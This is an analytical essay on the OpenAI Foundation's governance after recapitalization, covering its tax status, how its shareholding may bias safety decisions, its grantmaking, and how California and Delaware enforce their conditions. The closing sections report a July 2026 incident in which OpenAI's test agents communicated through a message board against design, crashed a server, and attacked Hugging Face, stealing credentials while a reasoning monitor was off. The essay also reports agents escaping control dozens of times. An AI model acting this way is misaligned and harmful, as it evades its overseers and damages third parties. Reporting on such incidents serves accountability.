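That test measures income, not wealth. Unsold shares that pay no dividend produce no income, and gains from selling them don't count as support. But if the Foundation sold $10 billion of shares and bought bonds paying 4%, the $400 million of yearly interest would count as private support. The Foundation would then need $200 million a year from the public to reach one third. If it relies on this test, it could eventually lose its public charity status by moving its money into safer investments.

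The loss of that status would threaten the Foundation's control of OpenAI. The limit is 20% of voting stock, which tax regulations normally measure by the power to elect directors. The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI's directors, so the Internal Revenue Service could treat it as holding nearly all the voting stock, even though its stake is 22%. The law exempts businesses closely related to a foundation's purpose, and the Foundation might argue that OpenAI's business is itself charitable work. That would be difficult to argue for a company whose directors must also weigh investors' returns.

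There is a good reason to leave the Foundation outside the ownership limit. The rule was meant to stop private families from using charities to control companies, but here it could remove a charity's control and leave the company to private investors.

The case for exempting the Foundation from the payout rule is weaker. Public charities usually have to keep persuading donors to support them, while the Foundation could fund itself from its shares for decades. In 2025 it made about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations, EconoTimes reported. That is 0.02% of its year-end wealth, though it had held the new shares for only two months. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Even the full $1 billion is well below the $8.4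 billion that a 5% payout would require. A young foundation shouldn't rush billions into bad grants, but California and Delaware could have required a payout that rose to 5% over several years after a listing.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that critics compare the OpenAI Foundation unfavorably with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has an independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year. The Novo Nordisk Foundation shows that a charity can control a big company and still give generously. But it isn't fully separate from the drugmaker. In November 2025 the foundation's chair also became the drugmaker's chair, after a dispute with the company's previous board.

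### How shares affect safety decisions

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of an OpenAI model. If a halt cut the company's $1.25 trillion value by 10%, a 22% stake would lose $27.5 billion, more than the $25 billion the Foundation initially committed to its grant programs. A charity that had taken cash would lose nothing. A halt could also delay Amazon's conditional $35 billion if OpenAI hadn't yet met either condition.

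The recapitalization made this conflict worse for ordinary setbacks. In the earlier example with $1 trillion of capped claims, the old nonprofit owned about 2% of any value below the caps. If a halt reduced the company's value from $500 billion to $450 billion, the old claim would have lost $1 billion, while a 26% shareholding loses $13 billion. But the old structure gave the nonprofit an even stronger financial reason to pursue extreme growth, because it would have received every additional dollar above the caps. It now gets about a quarter, plus whatever the warrant pays.

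Not for Private Gain warned that the warrant, which pays only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold, could lead the nonprofit to favor speed when the public needs caution. This incentive would grow stronger over time because the test comes at the end of 15 years. A six-month delay in 2027 would matter only if the company never caught up, while a delay near the end could decide whether the Foundation received anything from the warrant.

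The warrant also rewards risk. Suppose a cautious strategy would certainly make OpenAI worth $4 trillion in 2040, while a reckless one had an even chance of making it worth $8 trillion or nothing. A 22% shareholding would be worth $880 billion on average under either strategy. A warrant held on top of those shares, paying a tenth of any value above $5.8 trillion, would be worth nothing under the cautious strategy and $110 billion on average under the reckless one. If the reckless strategy also endangered people outside the company, neither the shares nor the warrant would reflect the full harm.

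OpenAI replies that the nonprofit should share in the company's success. Taylor wrote that the better the company does, the more the stake will be worth and the more the nonprofit can spend on philanthropy. That is a good reason to own shares, which also give the nonprofit a reason to prevent accidents that would hurt OpenAI's business. But a dangerous release could be profitable for years, and the company might never pay for much of the damage.

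The size of the endowment weakens the conflict somewhat. The initial $25 billion commitment is only about 9% of the stake's value, so the Foundation could lose $27.5 billion and still fund the commitment several times over. OpenAI's charter also forbids directors from considering shareholders' financial interests in safety and security decisions. But the rule is hard to enforce against a bias directors may not notice in themselves, especially when most of them also sit on the company's board and answer to its investors.

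### Ways to reduce the conflict

Selling shares gradually would reduce the amount the Foundation has at stake. If it sold half its shares over five years after a listing, it would raise about $28 billion a year at the November 2026 valuation. A halt that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would then cost it about $14 billion instead of $27.5 billion. But the Foundation would give up half of any later gains, and shareholders would need only 75% of the shares it didn't own, instead of 86%, to dismiss directors. The interest on the proceeds might also endanger its tax status. Fixing the timetable in advance would at least keep the directors from postponing sales, or safety decisions, in the hope of a better price.

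An independent manager could decide when to sell without knowing about unreleased models. But the committee would still know that almost all the Foundation's money was in OpenAI, so a manager would do little about the main conflict unless the Foundation also ordered it to diversify.

The Foundation could go further by keeping the Class N shares and its safety powers, and transferring its ordinary shares and the warrant to a separate charity with different directors. The people deciding whether to halt a model would then have no endowment to protect. The new charity could also fund research that exposes flaws in OpenAI's models, which Not for Private Gain warns the Foundation may avoid. OpenAI's December 2024 plan also included a separate charity, but it would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company.

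The separation would create new problems. As a large shareholder, the new charity might want growth and vote to dismiss directors who put safety first. A voting agreement like WellPoint's could prevent this by requiring the new charity to oppose any dismissal that the Foundation opposed. The Foundation would still need its own budget for staff and outside experts, and relying mainly on investment income would put its status as a public charity at risk. The two charities would probably need a ruling from the Internal Revenue Service before dividing the assets. Separation is still the best of the three remedies because it removes the endowment from the safety decision instead of only making the endowment smaller.

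A charity may not be able to sell the warrant, so OpenAI could replace it with ordinary shares. The warrant was worth about as much as 5% of the company at the end of 2025, based on the values in the Foundation's tax filing. Ordinary shares would still lose value if the committee halted a model, but unlike the warrant, they wouldn't become worthless if the share price ended just below a target.

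## Whether the proceeds should fund the original safety purpose

In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave almost all its grant money to community groups, few of which worked on technology. It has since approved about $1 billion in grants, and its main announcements include more money for medical research than for reducing the risks of AI. The law probably allows this spending, because OpenAI's charitable purpose is much broader than a hospital's.

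### How far the law limits the spending

Courts apply cy pres only when a charity's original purpose has failed, not when its directors prefer another. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California charity had leased out its Los Angeles hospital and wanted to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The court held that the charity's articles committed it to running a hospital, and that it couldn't abandon that purpose in favor of clinics.

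Unexpected wealth does not give a charity more freedom to change its purpose. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth roughly $10 million for charitable use in Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco. A takeover soon raised their value to more than $250 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, asked a court to let it spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. A judge refused in 1986, and the foundation stopped distributing the money. The same foundation published the 2025 petition on OpenAI.

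OpenAI's purpose is broader. Its 2015 certificate of incorporation, quoted in the San Francisco Foundation's petition, gives its specific purpose as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The clause adds that "the resulting technology will benefit the public" and that the corporation will "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The clause doesn't mention safety. OpenAI later amended it to drop the open-source commitment and define the corporation's purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

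The petition argues that this amendment could not lift restrictions on money OpenAI already had. It cites *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County* (1953), a California case on charities that change their purposes, and applies that case's rule to early donations and to products developed with them. If that is right, the 2015 clause could still bind much of the Foundation's wealth. But this would help people who want more open-source AI more than those who want the money spent on safety.

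People who want the Foundation to put safety first have better evidence in OpenAI's tax filings. For years, the filings described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need to make money. The 2024 filing dropped "safely" and the phrase about money, and said only that the mission was to ensure AGI benefits all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, drew attention to the change in a February 2026 article in The Conversation, and critics took it as a sign that OpenAI cared less about safety.

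For years, OpenAI told the public and the tax authorities that safety was part of its mission. Removing that wording from its tax return makes it easier for directors to treat safety as one good cause among many. In OpenAI's defense, the shorter wording matches the mission in its 2018 Charter, and a tax return can't change a charity's legal purpose. The Foundation's board also kept its powers over the company's safety decisions.

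The Foundation didn't need a court to apply cy pres after the recapitalization, because the charity still existed and could still pursue its purpose. Its directors can therefore choose among safety research, medicine and job training without a court's approval. An attorney general who objected would have to show that a grant had no reasonable connection to AGI benefiting humanity, or that the directors had approved it for someone's private gain.

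### How health conversions spent the money

Regulators faced a similar question when nonprofit health insurers and hospitals became for-profit companies. They treated the lost purpose as health in general and rarely required the new foundations to run another insurer or hospital, since the old one usually stayed open under new owners. The two foundations that received Blue Cross of California's wealth fund work on access to care and the quality of treatment. In Wisconsin, proceeds from the Blue Cross conversion endowed the state's two medical schools. By 2010, the United States had about 300 foundations created from health care assets, holding roughly $26 billion in total.

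This was a sensible use of cy pres. A for-profit insurer will still cover people who can pay, so the charity's money can do the most good for people the insurer leaves out. OpenAI's company will likewise go on building and selling AI, so the Foundation should pay for things the company has little commercial reason to provide, such as independent tests that might delay the release of a profitable model.

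Most conversion foundations have kept health as their stated purpose, but some define it very broadly. The Danville Regional Foundation in Virginia, created when a local hospital was sold in 2005, supports education and economic development. Schooling and income affect health, so this isn't necessarily a breach of purpose, but a town that lost a charity hospital might have expected more medical care. Evidence on how well these foundations kept to their purpose comes largely from their own descriptions of their grants. It doesn't show whether the patients who relied on the old charities were better off.

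New York went furthest from the usual model. Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield, a nonprofit insurer, had planned to put its whole value into a charitable foundation. In January 2002 the state legislature passed a law that let Empire convert but gave about 95% of the proceeds to the state and only 5% to a new health foundation. The state planned to use much of its share to raise the pay of health workers, whose union was politically powerful.

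Consumers Union and other groups sued, arguing that the state had taken charitable property and broken the state constitution. A trial judge dismissed most of their original claims but let part of the case continue, and the proceeds were frozen while the parties appealed. In June 2005 New York's highest court dismissed the whole case in *Consumers Union v. State of New York*, so the state kept its share.

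The money still went mostly to health care, but it paid for things that the state might otherwise have funded from taxes. Empire shows that a legislature can sometimes redirect a charity's assets to purposes its directors couldn't choose. But the court upheld a law written for one conversion by an insurer that operated under a special state statute. The ruling gave the directors of other charities no new freedom to depart from their purposes, and no legislature has passed a similar law for OpenAI.

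### What OpenAI promised and what it has funded

In December 2024, OpenAI planned for the nonprofit to fund "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science". Not for Private Gain pointed out that the plan made no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

OpenAI appointed a commission in April 2025 to advise on the nonprofit's giving. Its convener, Daniel Zingale, had worked for several California governors. The advisers included Dolores Huerta, a co-founder of the farm workers' union, and Robert Ross, who had led The California Endowment. They knew community organizations and philanthropy well, but none specialized in AI safety. The commission reported in July, and OpenAI promised a $50 million fund for community groups the same month. Taylor confirms in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the People-First AI Fund came from the commission's recommendation.

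In December 2025, the OpenAI Foundation awarded $40.5 million from its People-First AI Fund in unrestricted grants to 208 organizations, an average of about $195,000 each. This round made up nearly all of the roughly $41 million the Foundation gave in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) found that few of the recipients worked on technology and that they included journalism groups and dance companies. The Foundation later awarded the fund's remaining $9.5 million and committed another $50 million for 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

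When the recapitalization closed, OpenAI announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for helping society withstand the risks of AI. It set no deadline and didn't say how it would divide the money. In March 2026 the Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion over the following year and planned to build up its capacity to make grants, Fortune (2026) reported. By early December it had approved $1 billion in commitments, TMTPost reported.

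These are the main amounts the Foundation has announced since March 2026:

| Program | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First life sciences grants, including Alzheimer's disease | April | $100 million |
| AI resilience | June | More than $130 million, not yet final |
| Public health datasets | September | More than $125 million |
| Community groups | October | $50 million |
| AI for city services, with the Rockefeller Foundation | October | $50 million partnership |

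Health received about $225 million and AI resilience about $130 million. These five programs account for less than half of the $1 billion, so the final balance could differ. The Foundation is also funding other work, including on jobs and the economy.

The $130 million is also an uncertain guide to spending on AI's risks. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience program, divides it into four areas in *Resilience in the age of AI*: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. If the money were split equally, about $33 million, or roughly 3% of the $1 billion, would go to the safety of AI models. The Foundation has not published a breakdown. When Zaremba wrote in June, it was still finalizing the grants and had not named the recipients.

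One large recipient is SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. The Foundation gave it $17.2 million to expand its system for detecting new pathogens and produce results faster. Better detection could reduce one of the most serious risks of AI, that someone uses it to design a dangerous virus, and would also help against a natural outbreak. But it does nothing to prevent an AI system from deceiving its developers or escaping their control.

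The OpenAI Foundation has taken steps to do more on that problem. In an undated job advertisement, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, it was looking for a "founding grantmaker" to fund independent testing and research on how to understand and control models. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), joined the Foundation's board. He brings expertise that its 2025 advisers lacked.

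### The case for putting safety first

OpenAI's founders raised money by warning that AI could be dangerous. An early statement quoted in the San Francisco Foundation's petition mentions machines pursuing badly specified goals, people misusing AI, and an economy that grows without improving human lives. A donor who read such warnings could reasonably have expected the money to go towards preventing those outcomes.

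This argument has a legal weakness. Unless donors attach conditions to a gift, the charity only has to use the money for its stated purpose, whatever the donors privately hoped. The founders also warned about more than alignment. A program that helps workers who lose their jobs to AI addresses their worry about the economy, even though few people would call it safety research.

A more practical reason to favor safety is that other funders spend much less on it than on health. The US National Institutes of Health spends over $45 billion a year on medical research, including more than $3 billion on Alzheimer's and related dementias. The Foundation's first $100 million for life sciences adds little to that. The same sum could transform independent research on AI safety, because many organizations in the field are small.

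### The case for a broader purpose

Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving alignment. He now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle", because society also needs independent research, public infrastructure and new kinds of expertise. Taylor gives the Foundation the tasks of using AI to solve hard problems and preparing for the new problems AI creates.

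The mission's wording supports funding beneficial uses of AI as well as safety. Curing Alzheimer's with the help of AI would benefit humanity, and a foundation that prevented every accident but did nothing to spread AI's benefits would fulfill only part of its purpose. But almost any good use of AI benefits humanity, so the purpose would hardly limit the directors if they treated every such use as equally close to it.

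A better test is whether the work would happen without the Foundation. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) defend their grants this way in *Public Data for Health*, arguing that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. One grant goes to OpenADMET, which will publish data on how the body absorbs and distributes drugs. A company would struggle to recover the cost of this work because anyone can use the results. The grant is a good charitable use of the money, even though it doesn't fund safety work.

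The Foundation can therefore justify some of its health spending, but safety also has a strong claim to funding by the same test. OpenAI can profit from selling AI to hospitals and drug companies, while it has much less to gain from an outside group that looks for reasons not to release its next model.

### A separate charity with new trustees

Public Citizen and the San Francisco Foundation's coalition thought the first question was who would spend the money. In its letter to the two attorneys general, Public Citizen argued that the nonprofit had disqualified itself by letting the company control it since November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and then had to take him back. Most of the directors who fired him left, and in Public Citizen's view only one of their replacements had expertise in AI ethics and safety. It wanted the payment to go to a new charity fully separate from OpenAI.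 The coalition likewise asked for the assets to go to one or more nonprofits with independent boards.

The health conversions offer some support for moving the assets to a new charity, since Blue Cross's wealth went to foundations with new boards. But Blue Cross's main asset was a shareholding, while OpenAI's nonprofit also had a role in controlling the company. Moving all its assets would have required another way to keep the company under charitable control. Moving only the money could have avoided that problem and removed some of the financial pressure on safety decisions.

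An attorney general would have needed strong grounds to force such a transfer. Public Citizen pointed to a Delaware law that lets the state revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses, misuses or fails to use its powers. That is hard to prove against a charity that is still active and has agreed to new safeguards. The two states instead kept the existing nonprofit and required it to have at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board.

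New trustees would not necessarily spend more on safety either. The coalition wanted the money to advance the purposes it said OpenAI had abandoned, but Public Citizen also wrote more loosely that the assets should be "devoted to the charitable sector". Many members of the coalition were charities that might apply for grants. An independent board could have favored community programs even more than the present one does, unless its charter reserved part of the money for reducing AI's risks.

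The OpenAI Foundation describes itself as a separate corporation that operates independently of OpenAI. It is legally separate, but most of its directors serve on both boards. Several of its senior staff also came from OpenAI, including Zaremba and Anna Makanju, who runs its work with charities. Jacob Trefethen, the head of life sciences, came from Coefficient Giving, a large outside funder. Experience at OpenAI helps staff understand AI, but it makes the Foundation's independence harder for outsiders to judge.

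### Whether safety work could absorb the money

Funding for independent safety research is small compared with the Foundation's wealth. OpenAI wrote that the company's $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, would help make the fund one of the largest sources of money for independent alignment research. The AI industry's AI Safety Fund gave just over $5 million to 11 projects in one round, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

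A 5% payout would give the Foundation about $8.4 billion a year to spend. If a safety researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing, the payout would fund nearly 17,000 researchers. The field could not find or train anywhere near that many quickly, so much of the money would go to weak projects.

But this doesn't explain the Foundation's current spending on AI resilience. The roughly $130 million it announced in June is less than 2% of $8.4 billion. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That is slightly more than AI model safety would get if the Foundation split its $130 million equally. For now, the Foundation's small staff may limit its giving more than any shortage of researchers does. In August 2026 it was still hiring for more than 20 roles, including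 a head of grant operations.

Safety also includes expensive work that doesn't depend on a few specialists. Zaremba's plans include protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and medical countermeasures against new pathogens. Hospitals and local utilities need better defenses against AI-assisted cyberattacks. Independent researchers could use far more computing power to test large models, although they would also need access to the models. The Foundation could spend billions on this work over several years.

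Stan reports that the next wave of funding from other sources could reach $40 billion a year, depending on two AI companies' stock-market listings. If even a tenth of that went to safety, good safety projects could become much harder to find, and the Foundation would have a better case for putting more into health. But this money hasn't arrived yet, and safety research is most useful before companies build the systems it is meant to make safe. Delaying a grant for a medical dataset by a year is usually less risky than delaying safety research.

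### Goodwill and the company's own products

Critics worry that OpenAI's philanthropy serves the company. Not for Private Gain gave the example of a program that teaches unemployed people to use ChatGPT. Such a program might help them find work, but it would also bring OpenAI customers at the charity's expense.

The community fund has a good safeguard against being used to promote OpenAI's products. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes the latest round, which gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., as "product-agnostic", meaning recipients may choose any AI tool or none. But the same rule makes it harder to explain how the grants help AGI benefit humanity, since a dance company, for example, can spend its grant without using AI at all.

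Grants can buy goodwill even when recipients are free to choose which products they use. OpenAI promised its first $50 million while two attorneys general were reviewing its restructuring and a coalition of charities was opposing it. It awarded the first grants after the deal closed. Small grants to hundreds of groups may also make some of them hesitate to criticize the donor later. The timing gives reason for suspicion, but the commission had recommended support for community groups, and OpenAI has kept funding them since the states finished their review.

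The city program is closer to the company's business. The Rockefeller Foundation says the partnership will help cities use advanced AI to improve public services. If it succeeds, cities will probably buy more AI, and OpenAI is one of the biggest sellers. Cities could still buy from its rivals, and residents could benefit whichever company their city chooses. The two foundations could reduce the conflict of interest by requiring open competition for any AI contracts and publishing the results.

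Some of OpenAI's giving comes from the company rather than the Foundation, and the two are easy to confuse. According to Semafor, the company chose 14 policy projects to share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. A business may promote its products this way, but if the Foundation gave such credits, it would have to show that they were the best use of charitable money and not a subsidy to the company.

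### Whether the Foundation will fund OpenAI's critics

A charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI loses money when research shows that OpenAI's models are unsafe. It can protect that stake without suppressing any research, by choosing projects that are unlikely to embarrass the company. Outsiders may never learn which proposals it turned down.

SecureBio's grant shows how a recipient can limit this problem. The organization tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for their ability to help make biological weapons. SecureBio says it made clear that the grant would not influence what it says about any company's models, and that the Foundation agreed. The money goes to its pathogen-detection division, which is separate from the division that tests models. These safeguards protect the tests fairly well, but because the money doesn't fund the tests, the grant doesn't show that the Foundation will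 pay for scrutiny of OpenAI.

When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Redwood Research investigated with another funder's money. Coefficient Giving isn't completely disinterested either, since its main donors were early investors in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals. Most people rich enough to fund AI safety on a large scale have some financial connection to AI. A researcher who can turn to several funders with different interests is less likely to need the approval of any one of them.

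The Foundation could give up some of its power to choose which work to fund by endowing an outside fund whose trustees have no connection to OpenAI. The company partly did this when it gave money to The Alignment Project. Paying a grant in full at the start would protect the recipient better than renewing it each year, because the Foundation couldn't withdraw the money after an unwelcome finding. The Foundation could also publish its reasons for rejecting large proposals to test OpenAI's models, if the applicants agreed.

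## Enforcing the terms after the deal closes

California and Delaware let OpenAI's recapitalization go ahead in return for about 20 commitments. California put them in a signed memorandum, and Delaware listed them in a statement that it would not object. The two lists match almost paragraph for paragraph. OpenAI met the simplest commitments in the first year, including a deadline for adding a director. It is harder to tell whether the Foundation supervised the company's safety decisions. When OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, California responded under other laws.

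### How the Foundation controls the company

The Foundation controls the company through its Class N shares, which under the memorandum give it the sole power to appoint directors and a power to remove them. The California Attorney General also lists six actions that the company can't take without the Foundation's written approval. They include changing the company's mission, selling material assets and creating most kinds of new shares that could vote for directors. Without these vetoes, the company could make the Foundation's shares powerless without taking them away.

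The Foundation can remove directors, and other shareholders could also dismiss up to three of the nine in any twelve months with a two-thirds vote. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors couldn't install their own candidates. But they could punish a director for putting the mission ahead of profit, and the remaining directors would notice. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee can't be removed this way, because he may sit only on the Foundation's board.

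The Foundation could also give up control voluntarily. The memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board. The Foundation has the power to appoint directors and its six vetoes only while it holds the Class N shares. The states would probably get 21 days' notice, because surrendering the shares would be a change of control, but the Foundation wouldn't need their consent. If the board gave up control for nothing, an attorney general could sue its members for breaching their duty to the charity. A sale at a good price would be harder to challenge unless a court agreed that this charity may not sell control at all.

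Even if the Foundation keeps its shares, the usefulness of its power to appoint directors depends on who holds it. Not for Private Gain pointed out in November 2025 that nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. If those directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Class N shares would do little for the public and would chiefly protect the existing directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

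### Power over safety decisions

The company's directors may balance the mission against shareholders' interests on most matters, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice made this rule a condition of not objecting to the deal. It is the deal's strictest limit on profit-seeking, but it does not explicitly cover lobbying or other decisions in which the company's commercial interests might conflict with the public's.

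It would be hard to prove that a director had broken this rule. If the company released a risky model because it needed the revenue, its directors could say they were thinking only of the mission. OpenAI has long argued that it must stay at the frontier to influence how AGI turns out. A court would need emails or minutes showing that money was the real reason.

The Safety and Security Committee provides a more practical check. It can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the same information as its directors. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its safety and security actions.

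Outsiders can't tell how far that right extends. The committee's authority rests on a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024, and OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract. The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security", so the phrase might or might not cover a military contract, or a training method that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The states know more than the public, because OpenAI had to give California the contract and must notify it before making material changes to the committee's authority.

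The public wording is clearest about releases, but a model can do damage before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models OpenAI was still testing. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development" as well as deployment, so it can probably stop a dangerous test. OpenAI could remove the doubt by publishing the resolution.

The company must provide the staff, research and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. A committee of part-time directors could therefore demand engineers and full access to unreleased models. But most of the people who would have to make such a demand also help run the company that would have to meet it.

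### What the states can learn

Senior company managers must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet them twice a year. OpenAI must supply timely information about its operations before these meetings. Delaware has similar rights.

The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in its Class N rights. California gets the same notice before either headquarters leaves the state. The 21 days don't begin until the notice contains all the material facts. The states may hire experts to review these changes at the Foundation's expense.

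Three weeks is still short, given that the two states spent more than a year reviewing the recapitalization. The notice also gives them no veto, so if they object, they have to persuade OpenAI to wait or ask a court to intervene. The 21-day rule covers only corporate changes, so it did not require OpenAI to tell the states promptly that its agents had escaped from a test.

The public gets a report on OpenAI's progress towards its mission at least once a year. This improves on Delaware law, which requires a public benefit corporation to report only to its shareholders, and only every two years. But Ebrahim (2026) notes that the company's board decides what to report. OpenAI could therefore fill its report with medical discoveries and hardly mention any models that its safety committee delayed.

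### What happens if OpenAI breaks a promise

Disputes over the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court. Both sides accepted its jurisdiction, so California wouldn't have to argue about where to sue. But the memorandum sets no fine for a breach and no procedure for replacing directors who ignore its terms. A judge could order the Foundation to keep a promise and hold it in contempt if it refused. Damages would make less sense, because the public's loss from a badly supervised model is hard to estimate in dollars and the charity would have to pay.

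The memorandum is between the attorney general and the Foundation. The company is not a party in its own right, even though most of the promises concern its behavior. To enforce them, California would usually have to make the Foundation use its control over the company. A deputy general counsel of one of OpenAI's operating companies signed for the Foundation. That is common in corporate groups, but it shows how much the charity relied on the business it was supposed to oversee.

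California's most drastic option would be to challenge the recapitalization itself, since its promise not to object depends on OpenAI having told it the truth. But investors have since put more than $100 billion into the new structure, and undoing the deal could hurt the charity as much as anyone, so the threat is credible only if OpenAI seriously misled the state.

Both attorneys general can also sue under general charity law. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI", and Jennings said her office was "not shy" about litigation.

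### The first year

Not for Private Gain (2026) checked each of the commitments in September 2026. The table gives its findings on seven of them, updated to include Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board a few days later.

| Commitment | Record | Can the public check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters stay in California | Kept | Yes |
| Second director who serves only the Foundation, within a year | Kept on 9 September 2026 | Yes |
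| Committee can halt or delay releases | Two formal delays | Only from trial testimony |
| Company supplies staff and resources | No sign of staff for oversight | No |
| Most company directors are independent | Met, if the company's own judgment is right | Partly |
| Regular meetings with the states | No details published | No |
| Annual public report | None published by early September | Yes |

The best evidence that the committee has real power is Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial. He said that the committee had formally requested delays to two models, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that the company had not pushed back. He was describing his own committee's work, but he was under oath, and a committee that only rubber-stamped releases would not have delayed any. He did not publicly explain what was wrong with the models.

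The committee may have too few people to do this consistently. *Not for Private Gain* found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to deny the Foundation's oversight role. But his answer makes it more important for the Foundation to show who oversees the company.

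The campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card* goes further and wrongly claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. The memorandum is weak here because it only requires the company to provide what the Foundation reasonably requests. If the Foundation never asks for staff, neither of them has clearly broken the term.

Christiano's appointment gave the Foundation's board its required second independent member seven weeks before the deadline. The report card calls this the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI wanted good publicity after the Hugging Face attack. The timing makes that plausible, but Christiano has long warned about the dangers of AI, and OpenAI could have met the requirement by appointing someone much less likely to object.

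Christiano's arrival only slightly reduced the overlap between the two boards. In July, OpenAI had added two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards, so nine of the Foundation's ten directors were also company directors. Christiano's arrival lowered that share from 90% to 82%. He and Kolter can raise concerns and ask for information, but the other directors can outvote them nine to two.

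Critics had expected this problem. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, said in October 2025 that the safety committee's effectiveness would depend on its members and their relationship to OpenAI. OpenAI did not answer the reporter's questions about safeguards for the Foundation's independence. The states' safeguard is annual training, which the company's chief compliance officer helps to teach, for directors who sit on both boards. Training may help these directors recognize a conflict, but they still owe duties to both organizations.

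### Who counts as independent

Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they aren't managers or employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The board decides whether its own members pass this test.

Altman is the only manager on the board, so eight of its nine members could qualify as independent. But Not for Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Besides Altman, the six include Taylor, whose company Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major customer. Vélez and Vince run banks that use OpenAI's products. If all these ties disqualified a director, only three of the nine would be independent.

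That standard may be too strict. A bank that buys software from OpenAI doesn't necessarily depend on it, and US stock exchanges generally disqualify an executive of a customer or supplier only if the payments are large enough. But the exchanges exempt companies from the majority-independence rule if one owner controls the election of directors, and the Foundation's Class N shares could qualify OpenAI for that exemption once it lists. The promise to the states would then be the main protection, so OpenAI should publish the test it uses and name the directors who pass.

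The report card also describes deals with companies in which OpenAI's leaders own shares. The largest is a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum. News reports in January 2026 valued the deal at more than $10 billion, so the higher figure may include later additions. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all held Cerebras shares. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that was negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. A court filing in the Musk case put his holdings in companies that had dealt with OpenAI at more than $2 billion.

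These facts do not show that OpenAI overpaid. Delaware law allows a company to do business with its directors' other companies, particularly if fully informed directors with no stake approve the deal. OpenAI may also have needed Cerebras's chips regardless of who owned Cerebras's shares. But the memorandum requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, and OpenAI has not published the details of its policy. The public can't tell whether the policy worked without knowing who approved the contracts. According to the report card, a committee of the House of Representatives is investigating, and ten state attorneys general have asked federal securities regulators to examine Altman's dealings.

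### California's response to the July 2026 attack

The attack on Hugging Face was the first major test of the Foundation's oversight. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began communicating through an improvised message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents then took part in a weekend attack on Hugging Face, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible.

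These events raise doubts about the rule that only the mission may guide safety decisions. Someone decided to continue the test after the first warnings, and OpenAI acknowledged that its system for monitoring the models' reasoning had not been running. But a mistake doesn't prove that OpenAI put profit first. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about the warnings before the attack. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation.

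California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, which it announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In a complaint dated 16 November, the California Attorney General alleged that OpenAI had responded to subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If that is true, the regular meetings had not given the state the information it needed. The complaint also states that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

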